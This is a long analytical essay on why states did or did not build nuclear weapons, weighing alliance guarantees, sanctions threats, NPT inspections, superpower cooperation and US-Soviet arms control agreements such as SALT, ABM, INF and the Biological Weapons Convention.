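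Other changes in the 1970s could explain part of the pattern. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the main nuclear suppliers began to coordinate their export rules in the middle of the decade. Miller controlled for whether each state had joined the treaty and found a similar result. But Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may also have affected states that had not joined, by changing what every government expected. The treaty and the American laws began so close together that their effects are hard to separate statistically. In the same discussion by Saunders and colleagues, Julia Macdonald makes a similar point about the suppliers, although she notes that some scholars think their rules had little effect until the 1990s.

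The political scientist Etel Solingen argues instead that leaders who want their economies to grow through trade have their own reasons to avoid a bomb. Countries that trade a lot often also depend on the United States, so her theory and Miller's predict much the same behaviour. South Korea and Taiwan count somewhat against hers, because both were already growing quickly through exports when they did their suspect nuclear work. They became far more cautious after Washington objected.

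According to Highsmith's *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (2023), the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. This could mean that the threat of sanctions still works, or that few partners have wanted a bomb.

### When a threat makes the problem worse

Lanoszka doubts that the United States deserves so much credit. American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may have learned little from those cases. This is a fair criticism of the idea that the two cases served as warnings. It applies less to the laws Congress passed, because any government could read them.

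His second objection applies mainly to Gerzhoy. If a client wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it confirms the fear. Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee mostly by the conventional troops that back it, and that large, unilateral withdrawals drive them towards the bomb. In 1977, when President Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States extend to his country the nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. This baffled the American ambassador, because South Korea already had one.

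Another example with invented numbers shows when a threat helps and when it backfires. Suppose a client would lose 100 if it were abandoned without a bomb and 30 if it were abandoned with one. Building the bomb would lose it 10 whether or not it was abandoned. The client chooses the option with the lower expected loss.

| Situation | Chance of abandonment if it stops | Chance of abandonment if it builds | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of building |
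|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady alliance | 10% | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Protector seems to be leaving | 40% | 40% | 40 | 22 |
| Threat with a believable promise to stay | 10% | 90% | 10 | 37 |
| Threat that makes the client doubt the promise | 60% | 90% | 60 | 37 |
| Economic penalty of 25 for building, alliance still in doubt | 40% | 40% | 40 | 47 |

In a steady alliance, the client has no reason to build nuclear weapons, as Bleek and Lorber would expect. Once the protector seems to be leaving, building becomes the better choice. Gerzhoy's combination of a threat and a promise makes restraint the better choice again, but only if the client believes it will be safe after it complies. If the threat makes the promise less believable, the client builds, as Lanoszka fears. The economic penalty can work even when trust is low, because it doesn't need to change the client's view of the alliance.

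The example also suggests why compliance is hard to interpret. Macdonald points out that Taiwan may have believed American threats and still continued its nuclear work because it expected to lose American support either way. Korda (2018) concludes from the history of alliances that relying only on threats or only on guarantees is likely to make a client hedge by keeping some of the means to build a bomb in case it needs one later.

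Rewards, like punishments, can change a state's choice only if the state believes they depend on that choice. Miller argues that rewards work less well than sanctions, citing American offers to France and Pakistan. Andrew Coe, another participant in the discussion by Saunders and colleagues, replies that both countries expected the benefits whether or not they stopped.

Lanoszka concludes that a protector's best lever is its economic and technological power. This fits South Korea, where the specific threat in 1975 concerned reactor credits. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* also supports this conclusion. It finds that states with nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek the bomb, partly because these programmes attract monitoring and partly because countries that need imported fuel or reactors are more vulnerable to sanctions.

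Lanoszka's main conclusion is that it is easier to deter interest in the bomb than to eliminate it once it has begun, and Miller's statistics support this. The two scholars differ mainly over how much of the deterrence came from the United States. Lanoszka thinks some restraint was a by-product of other American aims. For example, Washington wanted a stable Korean peninsula while it improved relations with China, and it did not press Japan as hard as it could have for clear nonproliferation promises.

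### Six states that built the bomb

The best evidence against any account of American influence is the list of countries that built nuclear weapons anyway. Besides the United States, the Soviet Union and China, six countries built their own bombs and still have them: Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built a small arsenal and later dismantled it.

Britain and France were allies under American protection, but neither faced a believable threat of punishment. Before China's test in 1964, the United States handled proliferation case by case and seriously considered letting some allies have nuclear weapons. Congress had banned the sharing of nuclear secrets in 1946, even with Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb. The ban slowed Britain down but also gave it a reason to build its own bomb. The Kennedy administration tried to persuade France to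 give up its weapons, but by then France had already tested one.

France fits the protection account less well than Britain does. Britain started its bomb program before it had a treaty, but France tested its first bomb after more than ten years in NATO. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, so the American guarantee could not replace a French bomb. France was also sheltered behind the front line, so it could offend Washington at little risk.

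Israel, India and Pakistan lacked protection against the enemies they feared most. The United States had no treaty commitment to defend Israel against its Arab neighbours or India against China. Its alliance with Pakistan was aimed at communist states, but Pakistan mainly feared India. These cases fit Debs and Monteiro's theory, in which a client still has a reason to want its own nuclear weapons if its protector does not share its main threat.

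Timing also mattered, because by the time Washington could make a believable threat, each of these three governments had already decided that the bomb was worth a great deal. Dalton (2026) describes the countries as exceptions whose nuclear ambitions mostly predated the international rules against proliferation. Those ambitions also predated the American laws of the late 1970s.

Pakistan is the hardest of the three cases for Miller's theory, because it received substantial American aid. The United States sanctioned it in the late 1970s, but relaxed the pressure after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan depended on the United States, but the United States was not willing to use that dependence. Miller's theory can account for this because it requires a credible threat, but that requirement makes it less useful for prediction, because nobody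 can be sure in advance whether the enforcer will need the other country's help.

North Korea had almost nothing the United States could take away. It had little trade with America and no American protection, and it lost its main protector when the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States could still offer sanctions relief or other benefits in return for restraint. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, reports that one such deal, the Agreed Framework, froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. The United States repeatedly failed to deliver what it had promised on time, North Korea began secret enrichment work, and Washington abandoned the deal. CNAS also notes that sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, which gave other governments reason to doubt that compliance would bring relief.

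None of the six countries both depended on the United States and faced a believable threat before it began. Only Britain and France had firm American protection against their main enemy, and Britain began without it. The combined theories predict this pattern, but scholars already knew these cases when they developed the theories, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

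The failures show only when American influence was insufficient, not that every state outside its reach will build a bomb. Most such states never tried, and Sweden stopped trying without a formal guarantee or a direct threat. Proliferation has also been slow. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, calculates that a new nuclear power has appeared about once every seven years on average, and no country has joined the list since North Korea's first test in 2006.

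### Why the two are hard to rank

The evidence does not show that threats mattered more than protection overall. Protection probably reduced allies' interest in the bomb, but many remained curious about it and some were still determined to get it. Threats seem to have mattered most after the mid-1970s, by keeping dependent states from starting weapons programmes, and they usually had little effect on programmes already under way. Threats and protection also worked together, and Miller himself now describes American management of nervous allies as a mixture of coercion and reassurance.

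A patron can use both threats and protection without dominating its rivals. The United States still used both in the 1970s, after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity in nuclear weapons. The cross-country studies are therefore clearer evidence that strong patrons help than that a single dominant power is necessary.

| Account | Claim | Best evidence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek and Lorber | A nuclear ally's promise makes a state less likely to want its own bomb | Protected states were less likely than similar unprotected ones to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb | West Germany, which was interested despite exceptional protection |
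| Debs and Monteiro | Protection is enough if the ally shares all the client's serious threats and can deal with them | Pakistan, whose main enemy was not America's | West Germany, which seemed to meet both conditions |
| Gerzhoy | The protector must threaten to leave and promise to stay if the client stops | West Germany, which backed away under American pressure | South Korea, which cancelled its French plant without a clear threat to withdraw troops |
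| Miller | Believable sanctions deter dependent states from starting | Only Iran and Iraq, neither dependent on the United States, started after 1980 | Pakistan, which relied on American aid and still built the bomb |
| Lanoszka | Stable troop deployments prevent interest, and economic and technological leverage is the best way to reverse it | South Korea, where Washington threatened to withhold reactor credits | Taiwan, which needed American reactors and still returned to forbidden work |

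## What did inspections and joint superpower enforcement add?

Patrons mostly threatened and protected their own clients. Under the NPT, all member states without the bomb made the same promise not to acquire it, and inspectors checked whether they kept it. The Soviet Union, America's main enemy, helped to write the treaty. If the inspections or the Soviet role did much to stop the bomb from spreading, the case for a single dominant enforcer is weaker than South Korea and Taiwan suggest.

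### Did joining the treaty change what states did?

More than 190 countries have signed the NPT, and only North Korea has withdrawn. No state has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But a government that never wanted a bomb had no reason to refuse to sign, so the number of members is weak evidence that the treaty held countries back.

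Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 earlier statistical studies that tested whether NPT members were less likely to seek the bomb. Six found that they were, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. To make a better comparison, Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on what is known about the country. It then matched members with very similar non-members and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. In a given year, the estimated chance of pursuing them was 1.14% for a member and 6.65% for a non-member. A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains the method.

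An example with invented numbers shows why the matching was needed. Suppose 10 of 100 states want a bomb and the treaty has no effect. The 90 states that don't want one join, along with 2 of the 10 that do, and the other 8 stay out. About 2% of members will then pursue a bomb, against 100% of non-members, so a simple comparison would make the treaty look hugely successful.

Matching reduces this problem, but researchers can match countries only on what they can observe. If a dataset described Sweden by its wealth, reactors and Soviet neighbour, it would leave out Tage Erlander's private decision against the bomb, which came before the treaty, and researchers could credit the treaty with Sweden's later restraint. Governments that want a bomb also have strong reasons to hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor of this kind would have to be quite large to reverse their result,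 but CSIS doubts that statistics alone can ever settle the question.

The distortion can also run the other way, because some governments joined only under pressure and others inherited a promise they would not have made themselves. Iran ratified under the shah, nine years before the revolution that overthrew him. Members like these make the treaty look weaker than it is. The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, though the sixfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much. The estimate also cannot show why members held back. They may have feared inspectors, sanctions or a superpower, or felt safer because their neighbours had joined.

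### What a clean inspection report is worth

In the trust dilemma, with payoffs from 1 to 4, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections can give a government that confidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its neighbour is secretly building a bomb, so it plans to build one too. If inspectors who would catch three-quarters of secret programmes find nothing, its estimate falls to about 27%, and it holds back. If the inspectors would catch only one programme in ten, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 57%, and the government still builds.

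For the treaty's first two decades, inspectors had closer to a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation. They checked only the sites that governments declared, often in a cursory way, and never used their power to specially inspect a suspicious site. At best, the IAEA would have noticed within six months if a government had seized its own declared fuel. *Fighting Proliferation* recounts that this weakness was partly deliberate, because the treaty's framers opposed intrusive inspections.

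Iraq belonged to the NPT from 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, some of them in the same complex. The agency learned how far they had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

The 1997 Additional Protocol closed part of the gap. Governments that accept it must report much more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. These measures make a finding of no violations more informative, but accepting the protocol is voluntary, so the agency knows least about the governments that refuse it.

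Better inspections did not ensure that violators were punished. In 1992 samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. The plutonium programme stopped only under the Agreed Framework with the United States. Each of the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons can veto Security Council sanctions, so IAEA reports lead to sanctions there only if none of these powerful states objects.

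### How rivals could share the job

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) examines agreement among the strongest states. It starts from two common accounts of the NPT. One treats the treaty as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unequal deal on everyone else. The other treats it as a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons willingly agreed not to acquire them. Coe and Vaynman argue that each account is incomplete without the other.

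They argue that many states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will forgo the bomb if they expect others to do the same. A few states want the bomb regardless, and somebody has to stop them because their neighbours would reconsider if they got it. Coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without being forced.

Some invented numbers show how joint enforcement depends on the number of determined states. Suppose twenty states could build a bomb, stopping one that is determined to takes 5 units of effort, and a world with few nuclear powers is worth 10 units to each superpower. If three states are determined, stopping them takes 15 units. Neither superpower would do that alone, but if they split the effort, each spends 7.5 units for a benefit worth 10. With five determined states, each would have to spend 12.5 units, which is more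 than the benefit is worth. The two superpowers form a small group of the kind Olson described.

Acting together let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and also eased each one's fear of being exploited. If Washington had forced its allies to give up the bomb while Moscow helped its own to build one, the United States would have offended its friends and strengthened its enemy. Each superpower therefore needed the other to restrain its own side and not to rescue a state under pressure. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached the understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted to the disadvantage of other states.

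Ireland and others had called for a nonproliferation treaty since the 1950s, but the superpowers began drafting one only in the mid-1960s, according to Gibbons (2021). Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers delayed because each at first saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb. Then France and China built their own, and both became much harder to manage. In their account, once the superpowers had learned that nuclear weapons made allies independent, they valued nonproliferation enough to make the sacrifices it required.

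The hardest part of the negotiations concerned West Germany. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how the superpowers bargained between 1964 and 1966 over how far NATO could share nuclear weapons. The United States gave up the Multilateral Force, and in return the Soviet Union accepted that American weapons could stay on allied soil under American control. They could then agree on the wording of Article I, the ban on handing over weapons.

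Coe and Vaynman compiled a dataset of how the superpowers reacted after 1968 when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and it supported their predictions. Some hold-outs joined only after explicit threats or offers of benefits. The superpowers cooperated in responding to suspicious activity, and neither supported states seeking the bomb. That restraint probably mattered a good deal, because a state under pressure from one superpower could not turn to the other.

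In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The United States confirmed this with its own satellites, then joined several European governments in putting pressure on South Africa, and no test took place. But South Africa continued its nuclear programme and built six bombs in secret.

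### Was it really collusion?

The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers worked together, but in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) he argues that Soviet nuclear parity drove this cooperation more than French and Chinese defiance did. Once each side could destroy the other, both needed a stable Europe, and keeping the bomb from a divided Germany was central to that. On his account, nonproliferation was partly a by-product of the superpowers' wish to avoid war.

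Nuti also thinks the collusion was patchier than the theory suggests. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat saying that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had by then signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The United States was just as selective over Pakistan. Yet after India's test the Soviet Union also supported tighter export controls, to make further bombs harder to build.

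Francis Gavin, another historian, doubts that either superpower took its side of the NPT bargain, the promises of civilian technology and disarmament, very seriously (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues 2015, *Forum, No. 8*). This weakens the popular account of the NPT more than it weakens Coe and Vaynman's theory. In their model, the willing states comply mainly because they want few nuclear powers, and they would still want that if the superpowers never disarmed.

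*A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, challenges joint enforcement more directly. It argues that the rivalry between two superpowers had let hold-outs escape pressure, and that American nonproliferation policy became more forceful once the Soviet Union was gone. That may well be right, since a single dominant power does not have to worry that a rival will shelter its targets. But the rule, the inspections and the early enforcement all date from a time when there were two superpowers and neither could compel the other.

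So for the treaty's first two decades, two rival superpowers enforced it. This weakens the claim that restraint needs one dominant state, but it offers little support for the idea that restraint can work among equals. Each superpower was far stronger than the states it coerced, and both had an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states but not in giving up their own.

### What India's test did to nuclear trade

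The treaty's early years also show how much enforcement depended on the enforcers' interest. When President Nixon sent the NPT to the Senate in 1969, he told his advisers that there should be "no arm twisting" of other countries. Italy, Japan and South Korea had still not ratified it when India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate it. But O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, reports that officials wondered whether the treaty was dead. Skeptics of the treaty in Italy and Japan argued for delaying ratification and keeping open the option of a bomb.

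Washington ordered a review of its policy within five days. In August Kissinger's advisers urged him to press for ratification, and Fred Ikle, who ran the American arms control agency, suggested Japan and Italy because both were close to a decision. Kissinger was sceptical but agreed. American officials then let both governments believe that their supply of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratifying.

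Nixon and Kissinger had secretly told Japan that they did not want it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they wanted China to stay unsure whether Japan might build a bomb. Kissinger and others therefore had to assure Japanese officials repeatedly that the policy had changed. Japan ratified in June 1976. American pressure was not the only reason, since Japan cared most about its supply of civilian nuclear energy and was also negotiating with the IAEA at the time.

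Canada was blunter. In December 1974 it announced much stricter safeguards for its exports, and it eventually refused nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the NPT. It explicitly made uranium for Italy and the reactor for South Korea conditional on ratification, and both countries ratified in 1975. O'Mahoney finds that Canada's threat produced South Korea's decision, which many scholars credit to the United States. He suggests that Canada could be more direct because it had fewer alliances to protect.

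Canada had no nuclear weapons and could not have dominated Italy or Japan. But it had uranium and reactors that other countries wanted, and its government was angry enough to withhold them. Coe and Vaynman's theory does not account for this kind of enforcer. Canada's leverage worked only on governments that wanted civilian nuclear power more than a bomb, and South Korea kept pursuing its French reprocessing plant for months after it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

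### The violations that Washington hid

A public violation can anger other states, as India's test angered Canada, or lead them to give up on the rule. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the nonproliferation regime and found strong support for the idea that the regime's track record affects whether states comply. An enforcer that believes this has a reason to keep some violations quiet.

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) describes two ways in which exposing a violation can lead to more violations. A neighbour may arm because it now knows that it is in danger. More distant states may conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought and that they could break it with little penalty. In the paper's model, the enforcer hides a violation if it cannot make the violator stop and other states would follow if they knew. Otherwise it exposes the violation, to organise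 pressure or to reassure other states.

They tested this against declassified American records. The United States at some point hid what it knew about five programmes, in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In each case it thought the violator was unlikely to give in and others might copy it. It shared what it knew about South Korea and Taiwan, which it expected to yield, and about Brazil, which it did not expect to yield but which seemed unlikely to prompt imitators. Sharing here includes telling other governments privately, as Washington did with France over South Korea.

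The Israeli case has the clearest record. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and Kissinger thought Israel could not be made to give it up. He argued that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon reached an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons. Officials worried that if Israel did either, Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet nuclear protection, and countries as far away as Japan and Sweden would be less willing to accept limits on nuclear weapons.

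India's test is an awkward case for this reasoning. Nobody could have hidden it, and several important hold-outs joined the treaty within two years. But they first reacted as Kissinger had feared, and changed course only after threats from two suppliers. Exposure helped the treaty because those suppliers were ready to respond.

Concealment may also lead other states to arm as a precaution, because if they suspect that the enforcer hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. An international inspectorate has less freedom to choose which violations to reveal, which may be its main advantage over a powerful state with better intelligence. In Iraq before 1990, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw only declared sites, and the United States kept its own information to itself. After 1991 the IAEA began to use intelligence from member governments, but those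 governments still decide what to share.

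## Have rivals of equal strength restrained each other?

While the United States and the Soviet Union pressed other countries not to build nuclear weapons, they also negotiated limits on their own weapons. Neither could force the other to accept limits, and no stronger power could punish violations. Some of these agreements still held for decades, which suggests that restraint does not always need a dominant enforcer, but one failed on an enormous scale.

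### What satellites could count

In January 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on both sides' long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union refused because it was behind, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. Talks began in November 1969, after a large Soviet build-up. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements.

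The SALT I Interim Agreement froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep its 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would have to build more missiles to be sure of retaliating, so a limit on defences removed one reason to race. Each country could defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* also required new early-warning radars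 to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors.

Neither agreement allowed inspectors. Each side watched the other with "national technical means", mostly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. They took complaints to a joint Standing Consultative Commission, which had no power to impose sanctions.

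The Interim Agreement capped silos because satellites could count silos but not the missiles inside them. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile. Suppose each side has 1,000 silos, and it takes two warheads to be confident of destroying one. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left. With three per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The *Time* magazine essay *A New Approach to Arms Control* argues that multiple warheads made the SALT approach obsolete for this reason. It adds that the Pentagon had chosen the American totals long before the talks, so the freeze required Washington to give up little.

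Still, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to limits they had no legal duty to observe. Before the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, each announced that it would honour the terms as long as the other did. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Senate did not ratify the follow-on treaty, SALT II, but both sides formally observed its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

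### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Most early complaints concerned ambiguous activities, and the two governments settled many of them by agreeing on more exact definitions. In 1983 the United States made a more serious accusation, about an early-warning radar thirty storeys high that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The radar did not face outward from the nearest border.

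Soviet officials said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because of the direction its antenna faced. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control expert Michael Krepon, cites two former Soviet officials who recalled that a permitted site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure.

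The Soviet Union first offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That promise would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defences partly based in space. Washington refused to link the radar to such a promise. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to take the radar down without conditions, and the next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. Demolition began in 1990. Moscow wanted to clear the way for a treaty cutting long-range weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), and the two countries signed that treaty, START, in 1991.

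The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. At Krasnoyarsk, Washington repeatedly accused the Soviet Union in public but stayed in the treaty for the six years it took to get an admission. It could tolerate the delay because the radar would have taken years to finish, could have been destroyed quickly in a war, and was of little use for defence without many more interceptors. The United States corrected the violation by withholding something Gorbachev wanted, which did not require dominance. But this approach needed a Soviet leader who wanted a deal, and earlier leaders had let the construction continue.

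### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

States could let in inspectors to check for weapons that satellites cannot see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom do, even though an agreement would save them a lot of money. They argue that under any deal, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains by attacking or racing instead.

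Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose a secret project costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success in each period. Success would leave the cheat 50 better off than being caught and punished, so the project is worth 4 on average (10% of 50, minus 1). Keeping the deal is worth 10 more than being caught. The cheat loses that 10 if the project succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if monitors catch it first. If monitors catch an unfinished project with probability *t*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). This equals the project's average value of 4 when *t* is one-third, so weaker monitoring won't deter cheating.

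If satellites alone provide a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed" deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, with inspectors. Suppose that inspections good enough to raise the chance of detection, *t*, above one-half would show the inspecting side where to strike. The states can then make a deal with *t* between one-third and one-half. But if inspections become dangerous once *t* passes one-quarter, no level of inspection is both convincing and safe, and the states race even though both would prefer not to.

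The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that a secret effort is unlikely to succeed within a single period, before the other side learns of it. If a state could finish a weapon almost at once, even perfect monitoring would reveal the effort too late for the other side to stop it.

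Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. They did not limit armies or aircraft, because factories and conscripts could switch quickly between civilian and military work. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain did not want France, which was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, to discover how small British stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

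A dominant enforcer faces this problem too. In the 1990s the United States, which was far stronger than Iraq, demanded inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors to protect his personal security, even though he had by then suspended the programmes.

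They also use the theory to explain why the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded, since better satellites had removed the need for inspectors. The evidence is weaker here, because the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by 1972. Either change could have made a deal possible, or both may have been necessary.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better test. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Many were carried on trucks that could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count them.

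In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own stealth and radar plants, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked much alike. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory's exit that measured a missile's second stage inside its closed canister. It could tell the two missiles apart without revealing how the SS-25 worked. The final treaty allowed inspectors to stay permanently at the gates of one factory on each side and to visit declared bases at short notice.

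The Soviet leadership changed between the two rounds, as well as the inspection plan. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and he and his colleagues concluded that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorder. At one point he proposed more intrusive checks than the Americans would accept. Vaynman gives domestic upheaval a larger role in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make rivals more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's summary. The sensor made an agreement safer for both sides, but Brezhnev's generation might still have refused one.

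### A promise nobody could check

In April 1972, a month before they signed the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It banned developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, and it had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

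Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

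The United States kept its promise for reasons other than trust in the Soviet Union. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, after his advisers concluded that the weapons added little military value for a country that already had nuclear arms.

The radar and the germ laboratories both belonged to the Soviet Union, which was willing to break both treaties. American satellites found the radar during its construction. The laboratories looked like vaccine plants from above, and the Soviet Union hid their purpose for some fifteen years. It is hard to blame the lack of a dominant enforcer for the laboratory violations, because an enforcer could not have punished a programme whose scale it did not know.

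Exposure did not lead to inspections either. Britain, Russia and the United States agreed on mutual visits in 1992, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits soon stopped. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that the United States passed up the chance for routine inspections mainly to protect its own biodefence work. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection agreement that other members had spent years negotiating. The convention is still in force without inspectors.

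### Why the agreements ended

| Agreement | How each side checked | Main suspected breach | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Satellites | Disputes over ambiguous activities | Expired in 1977, and both sides kept to it voluntarily |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | Krasnoyarsk radar, dismantled from 1990 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Soviet programme, admitted in 1992 | Still in force |
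| INF Treaty, 1987 | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | Russian cruise missile | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Russia's suspension of checks in 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty ended because the United States withdrew, not because of cheating. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he argued that the treaty stopped the United States from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. The Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was much weaker, and many Republicans had wanted missile defences since Reagan's time. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it lacked the power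 to change Bush's mind.

Cheating did contribute to the end of the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile of forbidden range, several years after the tests began. This delay fits the sceptics' complaint better than Krasnoyarsk does. The end of the treaty's inspections in 2001 may also matter. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. Krepon speculates that Russia's generals wanted to recover weapons they thought Gorbachev should never have given up. President Trump had another reason to leave, because China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of missiles of the forbidden range.

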